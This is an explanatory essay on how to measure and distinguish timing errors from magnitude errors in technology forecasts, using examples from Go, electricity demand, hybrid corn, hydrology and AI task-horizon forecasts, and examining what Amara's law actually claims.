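# Timing errors and magnitude errors in technology forecasts, and how to correct AI forecasts for each

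## What technology forecasts claim and how they are checked

Technology forecasters predict when a technology will reach some point, or how large its effects will be. They can be wrong about the date, the size, or both. Companies, utilities and governments rely on these forecasts when they decide what to build and what rules to write, and researchers sometimes compare old forecasts with what happened.

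One forecast about the board game Go got the date wrong. In May 2014 the magazine *Wired* asked the creators of Crazy Stone, then the strongest Go program, when a computer would beat a top human player. They guessed ten years, and *Wired* warned that even this might be too optimistic. In *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, Oremus (2016) cited that guess in reporting that AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten the European champion five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo also beat Lee Sedol, widely considered the best player of modern times, by four games to one, according to Science News' *Year in review* (2016). Both wins came more than eight years earlier than the guess.

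A 1999 forecast of the electricity used by computing was far too high. In a *Forbes* article of 31 May 1999, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), the consultants Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that computers and the internet used about 13% of American electricity. They projected that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then surveyed the equipment, counted the same things and arrived at 3.2%, according to American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001), so the starting figure was already about four times too high. Koomey later estimated, in a paper summarised in Trellis' *Jonathan Koomey*, that data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010. That count leaves out desktop machines and much else, so comparing it with the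 projected 50% would overstate the error. But even all computing used only about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026).

Anyone planning for AI has reason to distinguish timing errors from magnitude errors, as the electricity supply shows. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Utilities therefore have to commit money now for power that AI data centres may need in the 2030s. If demand arrives five years late, a new plant is underused until then, but if demand never reaches the forecast level, customers keep paying for a plant they did not need.

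The second outcome has a precedent. Around 1970, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that electricity demand would keep growing 7% a year, as it had for two decades, and the Washington Public Power System began five nuclear plants because of this forecast. Demand fell far short, the company finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of its bonds. Some households in the region are still paying for the other reactors. Today's planners cannot be sure how large demand will be either. When the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on data-centre applicants in 2025, the requests in its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Underestimating demand is no safer, since a grid without enough capacity has blackouts.

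*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) argues that less uncertainty about the pace of AI would help governments make better decisions and help safety researchers choose what to work on first. A regulator who foresees an effect but expects it too late may bring in sound rules after they are needed, while one who gets the date right but underestimates the effect may bring in rules that are far too weak.

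Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Many people would conclude from it that technology forecasts err in one way about when effects arrive and in another about how large they become, and that AI forecasts should therefore be corrected separately for date and size. Whether the record supports these conclusions depends first on what forecasters claimed.

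### Three kinds of statement

Some forecasters name an event and a date, as in the Go guess or a prediction that a company will sell a certain device by 2030. An auditor, meaning anyone who later checks the forecast, can find out whether and when the event happened, and so by how many years the forecaster missed. If the event still hasn't happened, the auditor knows only the minimum number of years for the miss, which statisticians call censoring. The auditor learns nothing about the size of the change the forecaster expected. For example, the date of AlphaGo's win doesn't show how much anyone expected Go programs to change.

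Other forecasters predict a quantity at a given date. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists several such forecasts. One from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of American cars at 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and one from 1980 had the world's population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. These forecasts are the most useful here because a single one can yield both a magnitude error and a timing error. For the population forecast, the auditor compares the actual population in 2000 with 6.35 billion to get the magnitude error, then finds the year when the population passed 6.35 billion to get the timing error. The auditor can measure both errors only if someone kept recording the quantity and it eventually reached the forecast level. Computing has never drawn half of the American grid's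 electricity, so the 1999 forecast that it would has a measurable magnitude error, but only a minimum timing error so far.

The third sort of claim is about an eventual effect, with no date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a well-known example, Frey and Osborne's projection that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation "in the coming decades". The projection gives no year in which to check the number, and "susceptible" leaves open whether any employer will automate the job. As a forecast of what would happen, the figure will prove too low if automation ever passes 47% of jobs, but as long as automation stays below that, a defender can reply that the decades are not over.

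### Horizons, medians and milestones

The forecast horizon is the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it is about. It was ten years for the Go guess and is 24 years for the US Energy Information Administration's 2026 outlook, which runs to 2050. The task time horizon, which also appears in AI forecasts, is a different measure. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

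A careful forecaster gives more than a single number. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for instance, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a point called Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. A range shows how far from the middle the forecaster thinks the truth might lie. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) reports a range from the Energy Information Administration, in which data-centre servers in the United States use between 446 and 818 billion kilowatt-hours by 2050. The range runs from a baseline scenario to a high-demand one and has no probability attached, so an auditor could not say how surprised the agency should be by an outcome of 900. Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasters of the past also left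 out their degree of confidence. Stated confidence matters for scoring because someone whose forecasts come true half the time has judged well if they stated 50% confidence and badly if they stated 90%.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, for what they call the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had earlier put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at 50%. By November, all of them thought it would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption is part of the forecast, so if governments slow the work down and the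 milestone comes in 2030, an auditor cannot simply record the forecast as three years off.

A milestone is the event a forecast predicts, and it must be defined before anyone can check it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade a prediction that reads only "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report doesn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence), which loosely means an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The expert panel LEAP defines it as AI that outperforms top-tenth experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, and the panel's median forecast is 2050. Some of the 23-year gap between the two dates may come from the missing definition rather than from any disagreement about AI.

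Capability is what a system can do when tested, and effect is what changes in work, output or society because people use it. The task time horizon is a measure of capability, and an AI company's revenue is a measure of effect. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use both kinds of measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They had first extrapolated from the task time horizon, as measured by the evaluation group METR, but could not tell what length of task would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite length would. So they added revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to engineers at the AI companies. They subtract one from the speed-up factor to get the gain, estimate how fast the gain doubles, and extend that trend to the level they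 think the milestone requires. The milestone is hard to check because it depends on a preference that a company may never have to act on.

### How an audit works

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) documents in unusual detail an audit of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology carried out the audit for Open Philanthropy.

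Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents, partly for their analytical rigour, including a 1964 study by the research institute RAND and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. The analysts discarded one because it only cited other people's forecasts, and took 769 forecasts from the rest. Because this is a sample of serious published forecasts, the results may not apply to newspaper predictions or company promises.

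Next the analysts dropped the forecasts they could not check. Each forecast needed a clear time frame, an identifiable method and specific enough wording, and it had to be old enough to judge. Only eight failed, partly because the team used a lexicon to convert loose words into numbers. "Soon" became one to five years, and "significant" became more than 15%. Under the lexicon, "likely" counted as a prediction that the event would happen, "may" counted as no prediction, and "in the future" was too vague to include.

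Rules like these make an audit repeatable, but they also affect its results. Under the lexicon, "within ten years" covers a span, and the analysts measured a forecast's timing from the middle of that span, while "by the year 2009" means 2009. Suppose that in 1999 one person predicted something "within ten years" and another predicted it "by the year 2009", and it happened in 2009. The first forecast would be five years off and the second exactly right, although most listeners would have taken them to mean the same thing. Other words are too vague for any lexicon to settle. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

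The next step, finding out whether each event happened and when, is slow. The analysts looked for two independent sources per forecast, but accepted one where a single body, such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, was the authority on the data. A senior analyst checked the result. They completed this process for 435 of the 761 remaining forecasts and left out the rest because they lacked time or good enough information. The search can fail even when a forecast is exact. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources the analysts found disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.

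Deciding whether a forecast came true also takes judgement. Under Mullins's rules, a prediction that flying cars will exist by 2010 came true, but a prediction that they will be commonplace by 2010 did not. The first is about capability and the second about effect. The RAND study of 1964 predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight, rocket-type weapon that a soldier can carry. The bazooka, which dates from 1942, already fit that description, so the analysts suspected that they had misread the forecast. They rated every forecast for how much interpretation it had needed, and only 22% had needed none.

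The last step is scoring. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event fell within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. The Go guess, made in 2014 for 2024, would have counted as a success only if the win had come between 2021 and 2027. Graders also have to decide how to score a prediction with several parts. Mullins scored each part separately. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report*, which grades its own predictions a year later, requires every condition to hold.

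Besides marking each forecast a success or failure, Mullins recorded how many years after its predicted date each event occurred, using a negative number if it came early. The audit recorded errors in size less precisely. If someone had predicted solar cells of 40% efficiency by 2005 and the best that year reached 36%, the analysts would have marked the forecast "partially realized", and they would have used the same label if the cells had fallen short by half instead of a tenth.

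## Defining the two errors and converting one into the other

Mullins's label "partially realized" is too coarse to show whether forecasters misjudge sizes more than dates. Finding out requires measuring both errors, which an auditor can do on one graph. The graph plots the quantity being forecast, such as the share of farms that use a new machine, against the year. One curve shows the forecast and another shows the actual record, and both are called effect curves.

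The timing error is the horizontal gap between the two curves at a chosen level, measured as the actual date minus the forecast date. If a forecaster expected half of all farms to use the machine by 2010 and they reached that share in 2014, the timing error is plus four years. The magnitude error is the vertical gap at a chosen date, measured as the natural logarithm (ln) of the actual size divided by the forecast size. If only a quarter of farms used the machine in 2010, the magnitude error is ln(25/50), or −0.69. A positive timing error means later than forecast and a positive magnitude error means larger than forecast, so a technology that disappoints usually has a positive timing error and a negative magnitude error. In cost forecasts, the magnitude error is positive instead, because a disappointing technology costs more than expected.

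Because the magnitude error is a logarithm, a result twice the forecast and a result half the forecast are equally large errors, +0.69 and −0.69. In percentages they would be +100% and −50%. The two measures nearly agree for small errors, so a magnitude error of −0.03 is a shortfall of about 3%.

If a forecaster gave a single point instead of a curve, such as a figure for the world's population in 2000, the auditor measures both the timing gap and the magnitude gap from that point.

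### One error in two units

Suppose a quantity grows steadily at a rate g per year, so that the forecast for year t is F(t) = F₀e^(gt). Now suppose everything happens as forecast, but d years late. The actual size in year t is then the size that the forecast gave for year t − d, which is F₀e^(g(t−d)). Dividing actual by forecast leaves e^(−gd), and taking the logarithm gives

magnitude error = −g × d

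The magnitude error at any date is minus the growth rate, g, times the delay. For a quantity that doubles every six months, g is 1.39 per year, so a one-year delay gives a magnitude error of −1.39, which is a fourfold shortfall. For a quantity that grows 3% a year, the same delay gives a shortfall of only 3%. Conversely, a twofold shortfall corresponds to a delay of six months for the first quantity and about 23 years for the second.

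Real technologies differ as widely. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies and found that the price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, while the price of coal had moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no trend. AI systems' task time horizons have changed much faster than either price. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, estimated that these horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR updated its estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

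| Quantity | Steady change | Size if one year late | Delay that equals a twofold miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon, late 2026 (Faisal) | doubles every 3.6 months | a tenth of forecast | 3.6 months |
| Task time horizon, 2019–2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | doubles every 207 days | 29% of forecast | 7 months |
| Solar module price (Farmer and Lafond) | falls 10% a year | 11% above forecast | 6.6 years |
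| A quantity growing 3% a year | grows 3% a year | 3% below forecast | 23 years |
| Coal price (Farmer and Lafond) | no trend | as forecast | none |

Differences in growth rates alone can therefore make forecasters look bad at predicting dates in one field and sizes in another. An economist who is wrong by twenty years about when output will reach some level may be wrong about its size by less than a factor of two, while an AI forecaster who is wrong by one year about the date may be wrong about the size by a factor of ten. An audit that pooled the two fields and compared "years late" with "times too small" would partly be measuring how fast each technology grows.

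The same conversion turns a measurement error into a timing error. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a task time horizon of one working month around the middle of 2029. They wrote that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade AI agents would still be doing a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. At 207 days per doubling, an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by about 23 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the date by about eight months at the older doubling time and about four at the newer one.

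An auditor can state the same miss in months or as a ratio, as a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, shows. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February. Steady growth from five hours in mid-January to 24 in late December would mean doubling about every five months. On that path, the horizon would have been five and a half hours in early February and would have passed 12 hours only in late July. Her timing error was therefore about minus six months, and her magnitude error was about +0.78, meaning the horizon was 2.2 times as long as her forecast implied. These figures are very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus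 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the lower end there was no miss.

Statisticians who study families of curves face the same problem, and they call horizontal differences phase variation and vertical ones amplitude variation. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of several straight lines with the same slope. One can treat the gaps between them as entirely horizontal, entirely vertical, or any mixture of the two. Steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast with the right growth rate and the actual record are two such lines. If the quantity doubles every six months and reaches only a quarter of its forecast level, one auditor can call it a year late and another can call it too small by a factor of four. A third can call it six months late and too small by a factor of two, and no data on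 the curve would prove any of them wrong. Correcting the forecast by a full year and also by a factor of four would count the same miss twice.

When the growth rate changes, the formula should use the forecast's average rate over the length of the delay. AI's rate has been changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. In an extreme case, growth speeds up so much that the curve approaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that such a model may fit for only a short time but still fit over a very large range of capabilities. Near the steep part of that curve, a delay of weeks could equal an enormous magnitude error.

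### When the errors come apart

A forecast of an event that has a date but no size, like the Go guess, can have only a timing error. Other events, like the growth spurt of puberty, have both a date and a size. Marron and colleagues show one girl whose spurt came at about age nine and another whose spurt came at about fourteen, and the size of each spurt is measured separately from its date. But early spurts tend to be stronger than late ones, so adult height depends little on the spurt's timing or strength.

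A ceiling also separates the errors, because the curve stops growing. The usual formula for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve,

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling) and r is the rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives it from steady growth by subtracting a term that is negligible while the quantity is small and cancels all growth at the ceiling. An error in the midpoint is a pure timing error, since it moves the whole curve sideways. An error in the ceiling is a pure magnitude error, since it multiplies every value on the curve by the same number. A wrong rate produces both, in amounts that change along the curve.

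Early in a technology's life, however, nobody can tell a late midpoint from a low ceiling. Well before the midpoint, the logistic curve is almost exactly Ke^(r(t−m)), so halving the ceiling has almost the same effect as moving the midpoint later by 0.69/r years. Suppose a forecaster expects all farms to adopt a machine eventually, with a midpoint in 2030 and a rate of 1 per year. If the midpoint comes two years late, early adoption will look almost the same as if it comes on time but only 13.5% of farms ever adopt the machine.

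| Share of farms using the machine | 2025 | 2030 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.67% | 50% | 99.8% |
| Two years late, same ceiling | 0.09% | 12% | 98% |
| On time, ceiling of 13.5% | 0.09% | 7% | 13.5% |

In 2025 adoption is about one-seventh of the forecast in both futures. In the future where the machine is late, adoption has almost caught up with the forecast by 2036, so the magnitude error has nearly vanished even though adoption was two years late throughout. In the other future the shortfall is permanent, and adoption never reaches the 50% that the forecaster expected. The timing error there grows with the adoption level at which it is measured, from 2.4 years at 5% to about five years at 13%.

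AI researchers have already had this difficulty with real data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's task time horizons and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, though they warned that the two fits had different aims and were not directly comparable. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so a June midpoint implies a ceiling of about four hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that week is 40 hours, the implied ceiling was already about ten times too low.

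Ge and colleagues wrote that the data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and they did not present their curve as a forecast. They also proposed a model in which overall capability is the product of two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning that developers later trained into it. When one curve flattens, the other can keep the total growing. Every component in this model has a ceiling, but overall capability appears to grow exponentially as long as developers keep adding new components.

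A forecast of the whole path can help too, but only if the path has a feature to line up, such as a bend or a peak. If a forecaster draws thirty years of steady growth as a straight line, an auditor can get the same result by sliding it sideways or up and down. *Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data* (2021) calls separating the two kinds of variation ill-posed in most realistic settings, meaning that the data allow more than one answer. It cites a proof by Chakraborty and Panaretos (2017), in *Functional Registration and Local Variations*, that the general problem has a unique solution only if a single pattern accounts for all the differences in height. Otherwise the analyst has to restrict the possible answers in advance, for instance by assuming the ceiling is known.

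### A late start and a slow rate

A quantity's path over time shows whether a technology started late or grew slowly. Marron and colleagues distinguish a uniform shift, which moves every date by the same number of years, from a uniform scaling, which stretches all durations by the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every six months. If growth starts a year late and then keeps to that pace, the quantity reaches every level a year late, and the forecast is four times too high at every date. If growth starts on time but the quantity doubles every eight months, it reaches the level forecast for year three in year four and the level forecast for year nine in year twelve. The forecast is then 2.8 times too high after three years and about 23 times too high after nine. An auditor who saw only one date could mistake slow growth for a late start, and add a fixed number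 of years to the forecast instead of multiplying its durations.

A gap between two measures of AI capability can reflect a fixed delay or a difference in growth rate. Models' time horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but Kwa and colleagues found that both double at almost the same pace, so requiring the higher success rate is like adding a fixed delay of 14 to 18 months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-based horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that are still growing, which suggests that capability on real work is improving at a slower rate.

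The economist Zvi Griliches analysed a real technology in this way. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid maize seed across American states and districts, and described how the areas differed by the origin, slope and ceiling of each curve. As he explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), the origin was the date when farmers had planted a tenth of their maize land with hybrids. Parts of Iowa reached that share in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948, and Iowa's farmers also switched faster from then on. By 1959 nearly all the maize land in most of the Corn Belt was planted with hybrids, while drier western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at 30 to 60%.

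Each parameter had its own immediate cause. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, so the origin depended on when seed producers thought an area worth entering. The slope depended on how much farmers there stood to gain by switching, and the ceiling on how many of them would gain at all. This is the best case for thinking that dates and sizes can go wrong independently, but all three parameters depended on profit, so a forecaster who misjudged how profitable the seed was would probably have got all three wrong. Griliches also warned that a ceiling would rise if breeders produced better hybrids.

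### How hydrologists and meteorologists split the errors

Flood and rain forecasters have good reason to separate timing errors from magnitude errors. An engineer defending a dike needs to know how high the river will rise, while a reservoir operator needs to know when. The usual scores compare forecast and observed flow hour by hour, and because a flood rises steeply, a peak forecast a few hours early can look like a huge magnitude error. *Series distance* (Ehret and Zehe, 2011) introduced a method that scores occurrence, magnitude and timing separately, and *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations* (Seibert, Ehret and Zehe, 2016) improved it.

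The hydrologist first divides the observed and simulated records into floods and pairs them up. Floods that appear in only one record can't be paired, so they are counted separately. Within each pair, the computer divides the flow into rising and falling stretches, merging minor wiggles into their neighbours until both floods have the same number of stretches. It then matches the stretches in order, rise with rise and fall with fall, places points along each matched pair of stretches, and joins corresponding points with lines. The horizontal length of each line is the timing error and the vertical length is the magnitude error. Both are observed minus simulated, so their signs agree with those used here.

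The user still has to decide how much each kind of mismatch counts in the matching. With all the weight on timing, the method can end up comparing points at the same hour, which makes every error one of size. Putting all the weight on size stretches the lines sideways and turns the errors into timing errors. Seibert and colleagues advise against either extreme, but the user still has to choose the weights in between.

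They also tested whether knowing both errors gives better ranges around a prediction, using a six-year record from a small alpine catchment. Ranges built from past timing and magnitude errors together were wider than those built from ordinary magnitude errors alone, and they scored worse. Allowing for timing errors spreads the prediction out in time, and here the harm from that outweighed the benefit of the extra information. One catchment settles little, but the result shows that correcting for both errors isn't always better than correcting for one.

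Meteorologists face the same problem, since a forecast can put rain in the wrong place as well as predict the wrong amount. Keil and Craig (2009), in *A displacement and amplitude score employing an optical flow technique*, use a computer to distort the forecast rain map to fit the observed one. As the University of Munich's *Forecast Verification* explains, the average distance the rain had to move is the displacement error, and the difference that remains is the amplitude error. The user doesn't have to identify and pair individual storms.

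Technology forecasts rarely supply the data these methods need. A river floods many times in six years, giving many peaks to line up with simulated ones. A technology usually spreads once, along a curve that mostly rises, and the forecaster has often given only one point on it. An auditor can measure how far that point is from the actual curve in both time and size, but cannot tell whether the forecaster got the date, the size or both wrong.

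### Hard cases

If an event never happens, its timing error stays censored however long the auditor waits. Keil and Craig's presentation *FQM* describes an earlier version of their method that looks for matching rain only within a maximum distance and counts a complete miss as a 100% amplitude error. An auditor of technology forecasts could set a maximum delay, say thirty years, and treat anything later as a magnitude error. The limit would be arbitrary, and it would count a very late success as a permanent failure. Sometimes the quantity moves away from the forecast. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, while the actual cost generally rose. That is a magnitude error of about +1.1, and expressing it as a delay would make no sense.

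The meaning of a milestone can also change while people wait for it. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", a word that usually means a point at which AI progress runs beyond human control or prediction. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) rejects the claim. A forecast of the singularity for 2045 would be about nineteen years too late by Altman's usage but could still turn out to be right by the article's. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that even "artificial intelligence" has no precise definition and covers unrelated technologies, from predicting the shapes of proteins to transcribing speech. An auditor should therefore apply the meaning that the forecaster gave at the time, and set the forecast aside if the forecaster gave none.

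Stating a milestone as a number doesn't remove this problem. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. A "one-month task" timed on contractors is therefore a much easier milestone than one timed on maintainers. At 207 days per doubling, the choice between them moves the forecast date by 16 to 28 months, even if forecasters agree completely about AI.

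An effect may also arrive in a form that the forecaster didn't describe. Cotra doubts that the task time horizon will mean much beyond a few weeks, since people usually divide longer projects among a team. If AI agents could complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage a year-long project by assigning parts of it to others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, but might work for a surprisingly large class of software. Agents had already written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), which would take a person weeks or months, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. These projects don't fulfill a forecast that a single AI system would have a one-month horizon, but at least some of them fulfill a forecast that AI would complete month-long software projects, so the timing errors of the two forecasts can differ by years.

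## What Amara's law says and what would make it true

Amara's law is about magnitude errors at two forecast horizons. The usual wording is that we "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" but "underestimate the effect in the long run". If that is right, the magnitude error should be negative at short horizons and positive at long ones. The wording includes no arrival date, so reading it as "later than expected, but bigger" adds a claim about timing.

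### Where the saying comes from

Roy Amara was an engineer who joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952. In 1970 he became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit that helps companies and governments plan for the long term, according to Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008). The idea is older than his version. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates his wording to 1978 and quotes *Libraries of the Future* (1965), in which the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called it "a modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Bill Gates wrote in the 1996 afterword to *The Road Ahead* that people overestimate the next two years and underestimate the next ten, and the quotation collection WIST (2023) lists this as the first use of that wording.

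In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the science writer Matt Ridley notes that it isn't clear when or where Amara first stated the law. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told Ridley he expected it to have first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. *Amara's law* (Atkins, 2001) reproduces an email in which Richard Dalton of the institute corrects someone for crediting the saying to Saffo and adds that his colleagues disagree about its exact wording.

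Saffo says Amara thought of the law as an observation and a rule of thumb, and was a little uncomfortable when others named it after him. He also says that vaguer forms of the idea go back to the early 1900s, and that Amara's contribution was to state it crisply and apply it to business forecasting.

Saffo calls the phenomenon the "expectation/diffusion lag", which sounds more like a timing error, in which people expect a technology to spread sooner than it does. In *InfoWorld Futures Project Interview* (Adler, 1997), he said his most important rule, which he learned from an old cowboy, was never to "mistake a clear view for a short distance". But a lag explains only the first half of Amara's law. If a technology arrives late and then does what people expected, their forecast is too high for a while and then correct, rather than too low.

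The versions also differ in what people misjudge and over what period. Licklider wrote about what can be done, which is close to capability, while Amara wrote about effects. Licklider's long run is five years, which is well within Ridley's short run, because Ridley thinks we expect too much of an innovation's first ten years.

### Two ways for the curves to cross

Suppose a forecaster draws a curve of a technology's effect over time. Amara's law holds for that forecast only if the actual curve starts below the forecast and ends above it. A delay alone can't produce this crossing, because it keeps the actual curve below the forecast until both flatten at the same ceiling. A higher ceiling alone can't either, because it puts the actual curve above the forecast from the start.

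A delay and a higher ceiling together can make Amara's law true. Suppose a forecast follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint in year 10 and a rate of 0.5 per year. The technology grows at the same rate, but its midpoint comes in year 16 and its ceiling is 200. In year 10 the forecast is 50 and the actual figure is 9.5. In year 20 the forecast is 99 and the actual figure is 176. The curves cross just before year 16, at a level of about 95. The delay has to be longer than about 1.4 years, because at this rate doubling the ceiling has the same early effect as starting 1.4 years sooner. With a shorter delay, the forecast would have been too low throughout.

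The curves can also cross because the forecast has the wrong shape. Suppose the forecaster predicts that a quantity will follow the straight line 1 + t, where t is the number of years from now, but it actually starts at 1 and grows 30% a year. The forecast is too high at first (6 against an actual 3.7 in year 5) and much too low later (16 against an actual 51 in year 15). The curves cross after about eight and a half years.

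| Year | Logistic forecast | Actual: six years late, double the ceiling | Straight-line forecast | Actual: 30% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 9.5 | 11 | 14 |
| 15 | 92 | 76 | 16 | 51 |
| 20 | 99 | 176 | 21 | 190 |

These two forecasts need different corrections. Two separate corrections would work for the logistic forecast, because moving it six years later and doubling its ceiling reproduces the actual curve exactly. With only the delay, the forecast would be half the actual figure at every date, for instance 88 instead of 176 in year 20.

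Adding a delay to the straight-line forecast makes its long-run error worse. Level 4 arrives 2.3 years later than forecast, but level 16 arrives 4.4 years earlier. A forecaster who noticed that the early levels arrived late and added two years to every date would put level 16 in year 17. It comes midway through year 11, so the error would grow from 4.4 years to 6.4.

In both examples the timing error changes sign where the curves cross. The logistic forecast has level 50 arriving 3.8 years too early and level 99 arriving 3.2 years too late, and it never reaches levels above 100. The timing error changes sign at the crossing for any two rising curves, because a quantity is behind schedule when it is below its forecast and ahead of schedule when it is above. Taken literally, Amara's law therefore implies that low levels come later than forecast and high levels come earlier, rather than that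 timing errors have one sign and magnitude errors the opposite sign. This makes the law a poor reason for adding years to every forecast date.

As with the farm machine, a forecaster couldn't tell from the first few years which correction to make, because both technologies would look disappointing by year 5.

### Hype and disappointment

Many people understand the law as a story about public opinion. In Ridley's telling, an invention causes wild excitement, then little seems to happen for about ten years, and cynics begin to call it hype just as it is about to become widespread. He infers that our expectations must be about right at some point in between, which he puts at 15 years.

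Amara's law combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a single forecast is too high for its early years and too low for its later years. The second is that, across successive forecasts, enthusiasts expect too much when a technology is new and sceptics expect too little once it has disappointed. An auditor would test the first claim by sorting errors by forecast horizon, and the second by sorting them by the technology's age when each forecast was made.

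Ridley's examples mostly concern the second. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. That forecast was too low over seven years, a period in which people expect too much, according to Ridley's rule. It fits the story only as a sceptic's opinion, expressed after the early excitement. Bill Clinton's remark about the human genome fits less well. In 2000 he said it was conceivable that our children's children would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Critics called the genome project hype ten years later, but their disappointment didn't test Clinton's claim, because he was talking about a time two generations away.

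Even Ridley's own column gives little support for the 15-year crossing point. He traces the vision of a networked world to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, published in 1984, and says the vision looked overrated 15 years later, when the dotcom bubble burst. By his rule, it should have looked right at about that time.

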